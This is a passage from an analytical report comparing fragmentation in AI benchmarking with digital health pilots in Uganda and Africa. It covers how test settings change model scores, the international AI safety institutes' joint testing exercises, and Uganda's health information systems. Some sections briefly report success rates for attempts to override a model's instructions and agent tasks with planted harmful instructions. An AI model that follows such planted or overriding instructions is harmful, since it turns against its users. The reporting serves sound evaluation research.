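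*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) takes the results from Every Eval Ever, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and adds descriptions of each benchmark and model. It also replaces the benchmark name with a path of up to five levels. For example, for GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH", the path gives the benchmark family (MATH), the collection the score comes from (one by the company Artificial Analysis), the version of the benchmark (MATH-500), the set of questions (the advanced ones), and the metric (accuracy).

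After this cleaning, Reuel and colleagues have 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, about a quarter as many of each as Every Eval Ever. Part of the difference must come from their smaller collection of about 102,000 results, and the rest probably comes from merging names and counting variants as parts of one benchmark. Anyone who quotes a number of AI benchmarks should explain how they decided that two of them were the same.

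*Evaluation Cards* attaches four signals to results: whether a reader could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score agrees with other reports. Reuel and colleagues based the signals on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with engineers, evaluators and policy staff. Readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary. Where the technical view lists a missing setting, a policymaker reading the summary learns that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model.

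At least one basic setting needed for a rerun is missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. This is a low standard, since ordinary tests require only the temperature and the maximum answer length. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also require the plan and limits of the run, which no result in the collection includes. The median benchmark has 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, or about 3 of 28.

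Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an independent group had reported results. On average, the independent groups filled in 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers filled in none. This somewhat supports the suspicion that AI companies have little reason to make results comparable, though the settings could equally have been in a document that nobody had entered into the database.

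In the public record of AI tests, only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of benchmark and model. In digital health, by contrast, the usual complaint was that several donors paid for the same thing. When different organisations did report the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, because the 5% threshold does not account for how many questions a test had. Even so, AI evaluation has too little duplication by this measure, because with so few repeats, most errors in the remaining results would go unnoticed.

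Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. That is an encouraging sign of independence if it holds up, but the collection draws heavily on papers and leaderboards. It may miss many of the safety tests that companies describe only in their system cards, and companies use those tests to decide whether a model goes on sale.

### Who pays, and on what terms

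Governments pay for some of the best-funded testing. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. In October 2026 the British government said it would invest another £120 million in the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That equals almost two years of funding at the current rate. The same package includes £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab.

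The institute also funds outside research. The UK government announced a £5 million Challenge Fund, led by the institute, with grants of up to £200,000 for research on AI security. If it spends all the money, it will support at least 25 projects. A larger programme, the Alignment Project, pays for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, which includes more than testing. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists backers including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Halcyon Futures. This is closer to what aid reformers wanted from health donors, because several funders put money into one programme instead of each running its own.

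Many other payments are hard to label as funding for AI evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* acknowledges support from public funders in Germany, the United States, Denmark and Britain, as well as the MacArthur Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Most of these grants support individual researchers or their groups, and the funders may not have had this project in mind. Because much of the work happens under fellowships and general research grants, a list of programmes would do little to help a funder find out whether someone else was already paying for a similar benchmark.

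OpenAI and Google also make models that appear in the *Evaluation Cards* collection. This is a reason to want other sources of money, though it doesn't make the research wrong, just as Novartis's role didn't make the stock counts in Tanzania wrong. Developers also pay to test their own models and may hire outside testers. They rarely publish the cost, which could well be the largest part of the spending, so a map of funders based on public sources will overstate the importance of governments and foundations.

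Grant conditions are the hardest part to establish. The AI Security Institute's public description of its work includes the size and subject of its grants, but no information on whether grantees must use a shared results format, publish their results or maintain a test after the money ends. The grant agreements may well contain such conditions, but a funder that cared a great deal about them would have a reason to advertise them, since applicants need to budget for upkeep from the start.

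The institute does encourage compatibility by giving away Inspect. A grantee that uses Inspect will produce logs that the Every Eval Ever converter can read, whatever the grant agreement requires. Grantees probably resist free software less than a compulsory format, but it doesn't improve compatibility among groups that prefer their own harness.

There is no similar substitute for upkeep money. The AI Security Institute has yearly funding and what it calls long-term resourcing commitments, so it can maintain its own tests for much longer than a donor maintained a typical health pilot. Its grantees have less secure funding. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the grant programme of that name has closed to applications and is unlikely to run in a similar form in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A research group that used one of the programme's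 grants to build a useful test could not count on another round to keep it working.

### Counting digital health tools

The best-known image of pilotitis is a map of Uganda in 2010, covered with digital health pilots. Labrique and colleagues reproduce a version they credit to Sean Blaschke of UNICEF to show how many projects there were, and how widely they had spread, when projects had little means of sharing information. The World Bank's *ICTs to transform health in Africa* presents a map of Uganda with more than 50 pilots and predicts that most will never grow beyond pilots, because their designers did not plan for growth or did not use common platforms.

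In *eHealth or e-Chaos*, a later and much larger inventory, Karamagi, Muneene and colleagues searched for digital health tools used in sub-Saharan Africa from 2011 to 2021 and retrieved 983. Of these, 466 came from the Digital Health Atlas, a World Health Organization (WHO) register to which projects add themselves; 284 from a set of WHO country profiles; and 233 from published papers and reports. They removed 245, mainly because these were duplicates, fell outside the period or concerned digital health in general. About a third of the remaining 738 were in Ethiopia, Uganda, Kenya and Malawi.

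Karamagi and colleagues sorted the tools by purpose, user and stage. About 82% were meant to improve service delivery, and only three tools dealt with leadership and governance. Karamagi and colleagues conclude that the region has "an unprecedented level of duplication". As with the English-only AI benchmarks, many projects addressed the same kind of task and very few addressed other needs.

Just over half of the tools, 394, were "established", meaning they had run for at least two years and were due to continue. Karamagi and colleagues treat this figure as disappointing, though it is higher than one would expect if nearly all pilots ended when their first grant ran out. An established tool need not be national, since a project with a five-year grant could meet the definition while serving one district. The true share of established tools is also probably lower, because projects register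 voluntarily. Karamagi and colleagues found no reports of early failures, perhaps because developers feared how their funders would react.

The total of 983 tools may include duplicates, because the country profiles came without references. It probably also leaves out many tools, since those that Karamagi and colleagues found in publications were missing from the Digital Health Atlas, and two lists that overlap so little are likely to have both missed many others. Karamagi and colleagues suggest that the large number of tools should offset any bias from the missing ones. They are mistaken, because a larger sample does not help if the failed tools are the ones that never get listed.

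### What a count cannot show

The counts of 983 health tools and 195 AI safety benchmarks are barely comparable, so they don't show that fragmentation is milder in AI. The first count covers software in use across 46 countries over ten years, while the benchmarks are sets of questions that anyone can download anywhere. A benchmark needs no clinic, training or weekly report from a nurse. An unused benchmark takes up some of its readers' time, but an unused health application may have left a clinic entering data twice for months.

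Two entries on a list may not be duplicates, even within one field. McCann (2012), in *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing*, describes one project that tracks medicine shortages with Samsung phones in Moroto and a similar one that uses BlackBerries in Gulu. McCann, who developed software for UNICEF in Uganda, doubts that the two could have shared data. But Moroto and Gulu have different clinics, so cancelling one project would have left its clinics without a way to report shortages. The funders had paid twice for the software, and they could have avoided the waste by using one application in both districts or a common data format. On a map, these projects look the same as two that compete for the same nurse's time.

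Karamagi and colleagues' categories have the same weakness. Fourteen per cent of the tools they catalogued were for telemedicine, but that category could include both a tool for reading X-rays at a distance and a telephone line for pregnant women. To show that two tools duplicate each other, someone would have to compare what they do, whom they serve and whether either group of users could switch to the other tool.

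The equivalent check for AI benchmarks is easier. A researcher can compare the questions in two benchmarks, run both on the same models and see whether the second changes any conclusion drawn from the first. The existing inventories do not make these comparisons. Batzner and colleagues' software warns of a likely duplicate when a new record has the same model, benchmark, metric and evaluator as an old one. This would detect a result entered twice but not two benchmarks with different names and nearly the same questions, which is the kind of duplication a funder would most want to avoid.

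Wasted money is just as hard to measure from a list. The maps of Uganda don't include budgets. McCann complains that large aid organisations put their own branded software into grants worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, but he doesn't add up the total. Even reported costs may be too low. *Beyond pilotitis*, a study of digital health in China and Uganda, points out that agencies often leave out unpaid help from their own staff, donated equipment and discounts from phone companies.

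Batzner and colleagues roughly estimated the cost of rerunning every AI test in their database, assuming 1,000 short questions per test. Their middle case, which uses a mid-priced model and adds 60% for a second model to grade the answers, comes to 96 cents a test, or about $221,000 for all 230,000. The total would be about $4,000 with a cheaper model and no grader, and about $368,000 with an expensive model. Real costs would be much higher, since the estimate leaves out agents, long reasoning and human experts. Even so, a funder would clearly not lose much money on repeated runs of simple question sets. Any expensive waste is more likely to be in writing new questions, paying specialists and building test environments, and none of the inventories has prices for those.

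A count also cannot establish harm. The World Bank's blog noted that there was still no empirical evidence in Uganda that the new tools made health services more efficient. Without that evidence, nobody could say what patients lost when a pilot closed, or what they would have gained from a single national system. The AI inventories have a similar gap. Solanke, Batzner and Reuel document misleading labels and missing settings, but they do not trace a case in which a company released a dangerous model, or a regulator made a bad decision, because of these problems. Finding one would mean starting from the decision and working back to the tests. It would be more practical to begin with two groups that tested the same model and got different results.

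## Repeat tests of the same AI model by different groups

In 2023, the AI model LLaMA 65B had two different scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Neither score was a mistake. The higher one matched the score in the developers' paper, and the lower one appeared on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. Cases like this are the most direct evidence of how much the testing method affects a score, because the model and the questions stay the same.

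### How LLaMA 65B got two scores

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that score models on MMLU. All three gave the model five solved examples before each question. Their prompts differed slightly, for instance in whether they named the question's subject. The programs differed more in how they decided which answer the model had chosen.

- The original code, from the benchmark's creators, compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's next word. The model got the point if the correct letter beat the other three, even if some unrelated word was more likely than any of them.
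- HELM had the model write its answer, so an unrelated word counted as wrong.
- The lm-eval harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

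Falcon 40B trails LLaMA 65B by about 7 points on HELM but leads it by about 4 on the lm-eval harness. The weakest model in the table scores higher on the harness than on HELM, while the strongest scores lower, so no fixed correction could convert one set of scores into the other. Hugging Face did not vary the prompt and the scoring separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the differences. Volunteers then rewrote the harness's MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning its whole leaderboard.

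### One total, two perplexities

Two groups can also get different scores from identical results. For example, perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Evaluators add up the model's loss, a penalty that is larger when the model gave a low probability to what came next. They divide the total by the length of the text and raise *e* to the result. Some groups measure length in words and others in tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Tokens are often shorter than words, so dividing by the number of tokens usually gives a lower perplexity.

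Batzner and colleagues give an example in which Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same text. If *L* is the total loss, *T* the number of tokens and *W* the number of words, then:

- *L*/*T* = ln 5.47 ≈ 1.70
- *L*/*W* = ln 8.79 ≈ 2.17
- *T*/*W* = 2.17/1.70 ≈ 1.28

The text therefore has about 1.28 tokens per word, which accounts for the whole gap. Researchers use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. Someone who measured the original per token and the compressed version per word would conclude that compression had seriously damaged the model, even if it had changed nothing.

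Always dividing by tokens doesn't fully solve the problem, because models split text differently. Another model, OPT-6.7B, has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, which implies only 1.05 tokens per word. OPT's perplexity is about twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word. The per-word comparison is fairer because it uses the same denominator for both models.

### Rerunning published tests

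Batzner and colleagues also reran fourteen HELM benchmarks on three small, older models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) and compared each answer with HELM's official records. In 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the questions matched and most of the scores agreed.

The other three combinations involved Entity-Matching, a test of whether two shop listings describe the same product. The official and new versions each had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but they had no questions in common. HELM draws these questions from a table using a fixed random seed, which should produce the same selection every time. However, a newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, had put the table's rows in a different order. Anyone who matched the results by identification number would have compared answers to different questions.

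The largest disagreement among the matched questions was on a reasoning test, where Pythia's official score was zero. Pythia had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which HELM's settings treated as the end of the answer, so all its answers were recorded as blank. The rerun used different software to run the model, and its answers earned low scores instead of zeros. The same fault in a test of dangerous abilities would make a model look safe.

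On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. Chance alone may explain this figure, because the test deliberately has models answer with some randomness. If a model had a 4% chance of getting each question right, two runs would both be right 0.16% of the time and both wrong 92.16% of the time, so they would agree on about 92.3% of questions. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the official records kept one attempt per question and the rerun kept five.

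Pythia gave different answers to some of the matched questions, perhaps because the tests used different copies of the model, numerical precision or software. The shared schema helped Batzner and colleagues find these differences, but the old records lacked the details needed to explain them.

### Settings that change between releases

Developers also change their own test settings from one model to the next. For example, SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems for a model to fix, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them with a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500, removed the planning tool and turned off extended reasoning. It turned reasoning back on for Claude Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 runs, then went back to 5 runs for Opus 4.7, with reasoning at its maximum. OpenAI used the same 477 problems from o3-mini onwards, so its scores were more comparable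 with one another but not with Anthropic's.

Some of these changes matter more than others. Averaging 25 runs instead of 5 makes a score more stable but doesn't tend to raise or lower it, whereas leaving out problems can raise or lower it. A model that solves 350 of OpenAI's 477 problems scores 73.4%. On all 500, it would score between 70.0% and 74.6%, depending on how many of the 23 omitted problems it solved. That range is wide enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

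Changes in tools and reasoning can make an even bigger difference, because they change what the test measures. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI used the most common of 64 answers for o1 and the most common of 8 for o3. By GPT-5, it had apparently stopped using the most common answer, and it let the model use tools. Plotting the three scores on one line would mix progress in the models with changes in the test.

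Some of the changes have innocent causes. The weeks before a release are hectic, and a technical fault can spoil several planned runs. New models also have settings that older ones lacked, which is why Anthropic updated its virology test. But readers usually see only the headline number and compare it with the previous one.

### The first joint exercise: three institutes and one model

Government AI institutes have repeated one another's tests to study this problem. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes a first exercise in October and November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. Both were probably too easy for leading models, but the institutes wanted to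 learn about testing together.

| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD2.0 score | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight worked examples, but Singapore's first result was 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the limit on answer length and the way the software picked out the final number. After the corrections, their scores were 0.2 points apart.

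This is good evidence that some disagreements disappear when groups use the same settings. But the teams could find the cause only because they had each other's code and the model's full answers. A regulator with only the two published scores, 89.9% and 96.4%, could not have told which was right.

The 9.4-point gap on SQuAD2.0 arose because the American team had spent longer improving its prompt and had told the model to reason step by step. All three scores were legitimate, but they measured how well the model does with different amounts of help.

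Only the American institute ran MMMLU, which tests models in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples in the prompt were always in English, which may have caused part of the gap.

### The second exercise: languages and graders

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the main part of the second exercise, from February 2025. It covered two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set of 699 prompts concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions.

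Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia also ran them in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether different computing set-ups changed the results. A third AI model graded the answers, and then people from the participating institutes, including those of Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea, graded them again.

On average, human graders rated 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's as acceptable. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Answers in other languages were generally slightly less safe than those in English.

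The choice of grader had a large effect on the failure rate. Of one model's 400 Japanese answers, the AI grader rejected 41. The human graders rejected the same 41 and another 40, so the failure rate was about 10% with the AI grader and 20% with the human graders. For the other model, the AI grader rejected 11 answers and the humans rejected 30. The AI grader often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. The human graders could see the AI grader's verdicts, which may have influenced their own.

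The AI and human graders disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases) and Telugu (15.0%), and in fewer than 5% of cases in four of the ten languages. The disagreement rate also depends on what one counts. Vij and colleagues report an overall rate of 8.3% for French, but the French institute reports that the graders agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. They disagreed more often about whether an answer was a refusal, and the overall rate probably includes those cases.

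Translation sometimes changed the test. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", a much more innocent request. The Canadian team translated its Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers under Canadian law. As a result, a question about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test for copyright violations, because the poem is out of copyright in Canada.

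When an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different grades, their content really did differ more than 80% of the time, so the method did not cause every difference between languages. In Japan's own tests, attempts to override one model's instructions worked 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Using only English prompts would have made the results easier to compare but hidden this weakness.

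A second part of the exercise tested Mistral Large on cybersecurity. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the UK ran 40 hacking tasks ten times each in English and Korean, for 800 attempts in total. It also ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. The institutes had agreed on the prompts and software beforehand, which they found saved much of the work of reconciling results afterwards. The account gives no scores for this part.

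### The third exercise: agents

The third exercise tested AI agents that used tools such as email or a command line. According to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), it took place in July 2025 and aimed to improve test methods, not rank models. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

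Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models, which Seah and colleagues call A and B, each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others were harmless but might require the agent to read a file or web page containing a harmful instruction. On average, Model A passed about 46% of the tasks and Model B about 23%. One AI grader disagreed with the human graders about 23% of the time and another about 28%, and the AI graders were usually more lenient.

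An agent could pass a safety test because it was bad at using its tools rather than because it was cautious. Model B did better in Farsi than in English on the tasks about sensitive information. The Canadian team looked at what the agent had done and concluded that it often failed to carry out the harmful instructions in Farsi because it was worse at using the tools in that language. The team expects such models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. On harmless tasks, however, an agent that couldn't operate its tools failed the safety test.

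Even within the report, Model A's pass rate in English is 57.1% in the chapter on Farsi and 60% in the chapter on French. The teams may have differed in how they treated answers that nobody could grade.

The UK led the cybersecurity part. British, Australian and European Commission teams tested two more models, E and F, on 119 hacking tasks from the Intercode and Cybench benchmarks. They began with the same settings and then changed one setting at a time.

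| Setting | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Intercode or Cybench | Model E solved about 68% on one and 11% on the other |
| Temperature (randomness) | Raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's Intercode score fell by about 39%; Model F showed no clear effect |
| Text allowance | Doubled from 2.5 to 5 million tokens | Almost no extra successes |
| Prompt | Added reasoning instructions or an example | No significant effect overall |
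| Tools | Removed the Python tool or the command-line tools | No significant effect overall, but much more text used |

The results are less alarming than those of the first exercise because several changes made little difference. The agents often worked around a missing tool, for example by running Python from the command line. But Model E and Model F were both fairly weak at the harder tasks. A stronger model might make good use of a larger token allowance, so 2.5 million tokens may not be enough for every model.

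The temperature result also shows that two models set to the same temperature can differ in other settings that affect their output. Model F had limits that excluded unlikely words, and Model E did not. Seah and colleagues suggest that these limits protected Model F when the temperature rose.

Their list of key findings reports that Model F's accuracy fell, and *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, repeats this. The detailed analyses consistently attribute the drop to Model E, so the list probably has the two models reversed, and anyone who read only the summary would tune the wrong one.

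Groups can also disagree because they score repeated attempts differently. In ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F solved 45 tasks in some attempts but not others. A group that reports the average success rate will therefore publish a lower figure than one that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The second figure may be more useful for judging the risk of hacking, because an attacker can usually try again.

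Some failures were caused by faults in the tests rather than by the models. One task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another needed a file from the internet that the test environment could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A second institute using the same set-up would have repeated these failures.

### From a different score to a different decision

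These studies show that the test method can change a score by ten points or more, enough to matter if a decision depends on a cut-off. If a developer added safeguards to any model that scored above 55% on a test, a model whose scores varied like LLaMA 65B's would get them under one method but not another. But no safety decision depended on LLaMA's MMLU score, or on the reversed order of the two Claude models in the virology test.

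The joint exercises weren't part of any safety decision, so they could not have uncovered a wrong one. Most of the models were already free to download. The institutes also warned against using the 2025 language results to judge whether a system was fit for release.

To show that a difference in method caused a bad decision, someone would need a dated decision, the result that the decision-maker relied on, and a rerun that was a better test and gave a result on the other side of the threshold. If a company withheld a model because of a faulty high score, it would have lost money but harmed nobody's safety.

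The exercises also became less like independent repeats over time. In the first, three teams set up the same tests separately and found out why their results differed. In the second and third, the institutes mostly shared one set-up and divided the work. This was more efficient, and the planned changes to individual settings were informative, but the institutes had fewer chances to discover a mistake common to all of them.

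### When the settings should differ

Testing every model with the same settings can understate what some of them can do. One such setting is the scaffold, the software that gives an agent's model its tools and manages its steps. Batzner and colleagues' database includes results from CORE-Bench Hard, a test in which agents try to reproduce the findings of published research. In those results, the best scaffold was different for two versions of the same company's model.

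| Model | With the Claude Code scaffold | With the CORE-Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

A group that tested both models with CORE-Agent would conclude that the newer one, Opus 4.5, was 9 points worse, while a group that used Claude Code would conclude that it was 36 points better. Both comparisons use fixed settings, but the first does not measure most of what Opus 4.5 can do.

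The case for elicitation is strong when testing for dangerous abilities, because someone who wants help with an attack won't stop at a standard prompt. A low score from a standard prompt is therefore poor evidence of safety. UK AISI recommends trying different settings for each model on a few representative tasks before the full test, and setting a text allowance large enough that extra text no longer helps.

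But tuning makes scores harder to compare. If evaluators spend a week on one model's prompt and an afternoon on another's, part of the gap in scores will reflect that difference in effort. Hugging Face considered choosing whichever scoring method gave the highest average, to bring out as much ability as possible, but worried that this might help weaker models too much, because comparing only the four letters rules out every other answer the model might have given. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) set out to use the same prompts for every model but made an exception for Claude.

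The purpose of the test should probably decide whether evaluators use fixed settings or try to get the best performance they can from the model. Fixed settings suit a comparison between models, or a check of how a product treats ordinary users. To test whether a model could help build a weapon, evaluators need to make their best effort and record how much effort they made. They can tune the prompt on separate practice questions to avoid fitting it to the test. Where money allows, they can publish both the fixed-settings score and the best-effort score. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes found in its first exercise that a range of results from different prompts described the model better than any single result.

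Who does the tuning also matters. A company has commercial reasons to get the highest possible score on a coding benchmark, but much less reason to try hard on a weapons test, where a high score can mean extra safeguards or a delayed release. Outside evaluators are therefore likely to be most useful on dangerous-capability tests, if they have enough time and access to do the elicitation themselves.

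## Case studies of national remedies for scattered digital health projects

The national AI institutes could agree on how to test a model, but they couldn't make anyone else test it that way. Health ministries have more power over digital health projects, because they run many of the clinics where the projects take place. Uganda made the bluntest use of this power when, in 2012, it told donors and their partners not to start any more projects without permission.

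### Uganda chooses one database

Uganda's health ministry kept its national figures in small databases, using Microsoft Access from 1997 to 2001 and then EpiInfo, according to Kiberu, Mars and Scott (2017), in *Barriers and opportunities to implementation of sustainable e-Health programmes in Uganda*. Districts sent in their reports on paper. In January 2011 the ministry made DHIS2 the only approved national system for routine health statistics. McCann describes a young ministry employee transferring dozens of the old Access databases to the new system.

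The University of Oslo adapted DHIS2 to the ministry's reporting requirements. After a pilot, the system reached all 112 districts by July 2012. *Beyond pilotitis* cites an evaluation in which completeness rose from 36% to 85% for monthly outpatient reports and from 21% to 56% for inpatient reports by the 2012/13 financial year. Both kinds of report also arrived more punctually.

The decision settled where national data should end up. It did not stop anyone from launching an application that couldn't send data there.

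### The moratorium and its conditions

The ministry issued the moratorium in January 2012 (reference ADM 45/273/01). According to Zere, writing for the Ugandan health-rights organisation CEHURD, it halted new digital health projects until the ministry had written policy guidelines, but a project could still go ahead with administrative approval.

New projects had to work with other systems, be sustainable, and comply with Uganda's cyber laws and the ministry's data requirements. The ministry's motives were partly financial. In *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda’s eHealth environment*, Mukooyo, Lutwama and colleagues (2015) explain that it wanted public and donor money to benefit the general population as much as possible, and that uncoordinated pilots hindered this. Zere puts more weight on legal gaps, such as the lack of rules on data protection. The two concerns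 call for different checks, since a project can protect patients' data and still duplicate another project.

The body that would apply these conditions was still being set up. In the comments under McCann's article, a member of the ministry's digital health working group wrote that the group was reviewing many pilots to find those that fitted the national framework and could last and grow. Another reader advertised a joint ministry and UNICEF job for a consultant to help establish a new working group.

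Writing the policy took much longer than issuing the order. Mukooyo and colleagues, who include ministry and UNICEF staff, describe an agreed policy as one of the main preconditions for lifting the moratorium. Kiberu and colleagues cite a national policy from 2013, but in January 2015 the ministry was still consulting on "draft 0" of a new framework. It invited 359 people to a workshop in Kampala, and 163 came. The organisers asked each participant to write one priority on a card and pin it under a heading. Of the 132 cards, 31 were about technical standards, including 15 about making systems work together. Only two were about financial management, although donors were paying for most of the projects. The limit of one card each may partly explain the low number, but a policy that does not specify who pays for upkeep is unlikely to prevent abandoned projects.

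### mTrac reaches every district

mTrac, which collects weekly reports from clinics by text message, was one of the few systems that the ministry allowed to expand. The Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics tried it in two districts in 2009 and 2010. In 2011 Britain's aid department, DFID, proposed to the ministry, the WHO and UNICEF that they expand it nationwide within a year. By March 2012 about 1,000 facilities in 28 districts were using it, and by March 2013 it had reached every government facility in all 112 districts. By June 2015 it also covered most private and charitable facilities, bringing the total to about 4,400.

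Each week a health worker sends a series of short messages from their own phone. Each message starts with a keyword for one part of a standard ministry form, which covers notifiable diseases, malaria treatment and stocks of malaria medicine. District staff check and correct the messages in a central database, and the software then passes the approved figures to DHIS2. A report of cholera or viral haemorrhagic fever also triggers an immediate alert to district and national officials.

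mTrac resembles SMS for Life in Tanzania in design, but it used the ministry's existing form from the start, so clinics didn't have to count anything new and nobody had to reconcile its definitions with the national ones later. According to *Beyond pilotitis*, the designers deliberately accepted the ministry's forms as they were to win officials over, and left improvements until mTrac was secure.

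It cost about US$4.5 million to set up, or roughly $1,000 for each facility it had reached by 2015. International donors provided most of the money, which paid for software, training, computers and modems for the districts, national policy work, and a complaints hotline. The ministry took over some of the running costs, mainly internet connections and software maintenance, but not text messages.

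Over 18 months, the share of facilities without the main malaria drug fell from 25% to 14%. The hotline, which anyone could text for free, received 9,214 messages in 2014/15, and officials judged about 40% of them specific enough to act on. Of the complaints that districts handled, 64% were resolved within two weeks.

At first, village health volunteers also reported their stocks through mTrac. The organisers suspended this reporting because the national supply chain couldn't respond to the growing number of shortages. SMS for Life had faced the same problem.

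A national system also means that one change disrupts everyone. In the first quarter of 2015/16, the ministry changed its reporting requirements, so every district needed new training and materials.

| Reporting rate | Districts in first quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 18 | 24 |
| 80–99% | 16 | 37 | 59 |
| 50–79% | 53 | 45 | 26 |
| Under 50% | 39 | 12 | 3 |

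More than a third of districts sent in under half of their reports in the quarter of the change, but two quarters later almost no districts were still doing so. The figures don't include the quarter before the change, so they are better evidence of the recovery than of the fall. Still, *Beyond pilotitis* describes such temporary drops as typical whenever the ministry changes the system.

### How much of this the moratorium caused

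The dates suggest that the moratorium did not produce these results, since both of the systems that succeeded were already under way when it was ordered. The ministry had chosen DHIS2 a year earlier. DFID had proposed the expansion of mTrac in 2011, and Kiberu and colleagues date its launch to December of that year, a month before the order.

The rise in outpatient reporting is therefore mostly evidence about the effect of DHIS2. Stopping new projects does not in itself lead clinics to submit outpatient forms, though the moratorium may have helped a little if it spared them from entering data for another pilot.

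All the main results also compare Uganda only with its own past, not with districts that lacked the new system. Stocks of malaria medicine might have improved because more medicine arrived. If the stock-out figures came from clinics' own reports, they could have improved without any change in supply. For example, if 50 of 100 clinics report and 12 of those have run out, the stock-out rate is 24%. If 30 well-stocked clinics then start reporting, the rate falls to 12 out of 80, or 15%, although no clinic's stock has changed.

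Much of the favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in the outcome. *Beyond pilotitis* has three authors, one of whom worked for UNICEF in Kampala and made the well-known 2010 map of Ugandan pilots. McCann worked for UNICEF too. UNICEF helped to document the problem and recruited for the group that would judge the solutions. Its innovation unit had also developed RapidSMS, the open-source software underneath mTrac, one of the few systems to be approved. The ministry may still have chosen well, since mTrac met the conditions. But a reader of McCann's article worried that personal connections would decide which projects were approved, and an independent evaluation would address that worry better than UNICEF's own account.

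A proper test of the moratorium would require knowing which projects applied, which ones the working group refused and which ones changed their designs to get approval. *Beyond pilotitis* reports only that the ministry let a handful expand. The order probably helped mTrac by keeping rivals away while it spread, and probably gave officials an excuse to say no to donors, but the choice of one database and the $4.5 million probably mattered more.

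Uganda still ended up with many digital tools. Digital Square's *Digital health systems to support pandemic response in Uganda* (2021), a survey with American government funding, found 91 tools in use between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 42 operated nationally, a much higher share than one would expect if most pilots were failing. However, the survey counts general-purpose products such as TweetDeck, a program for managing Twitter accounts, and its tables list one tool twice under different spellings. It also isn't comparable with the 2010 map, so it can't show whether new projects slowed down after 2012. At least eight of the tools, including mTrac, carry a DHIS2 label, which is more useful evidence because it suggests that the ministry's policy gave later projects a platform to build on.

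### Uganda since 2020

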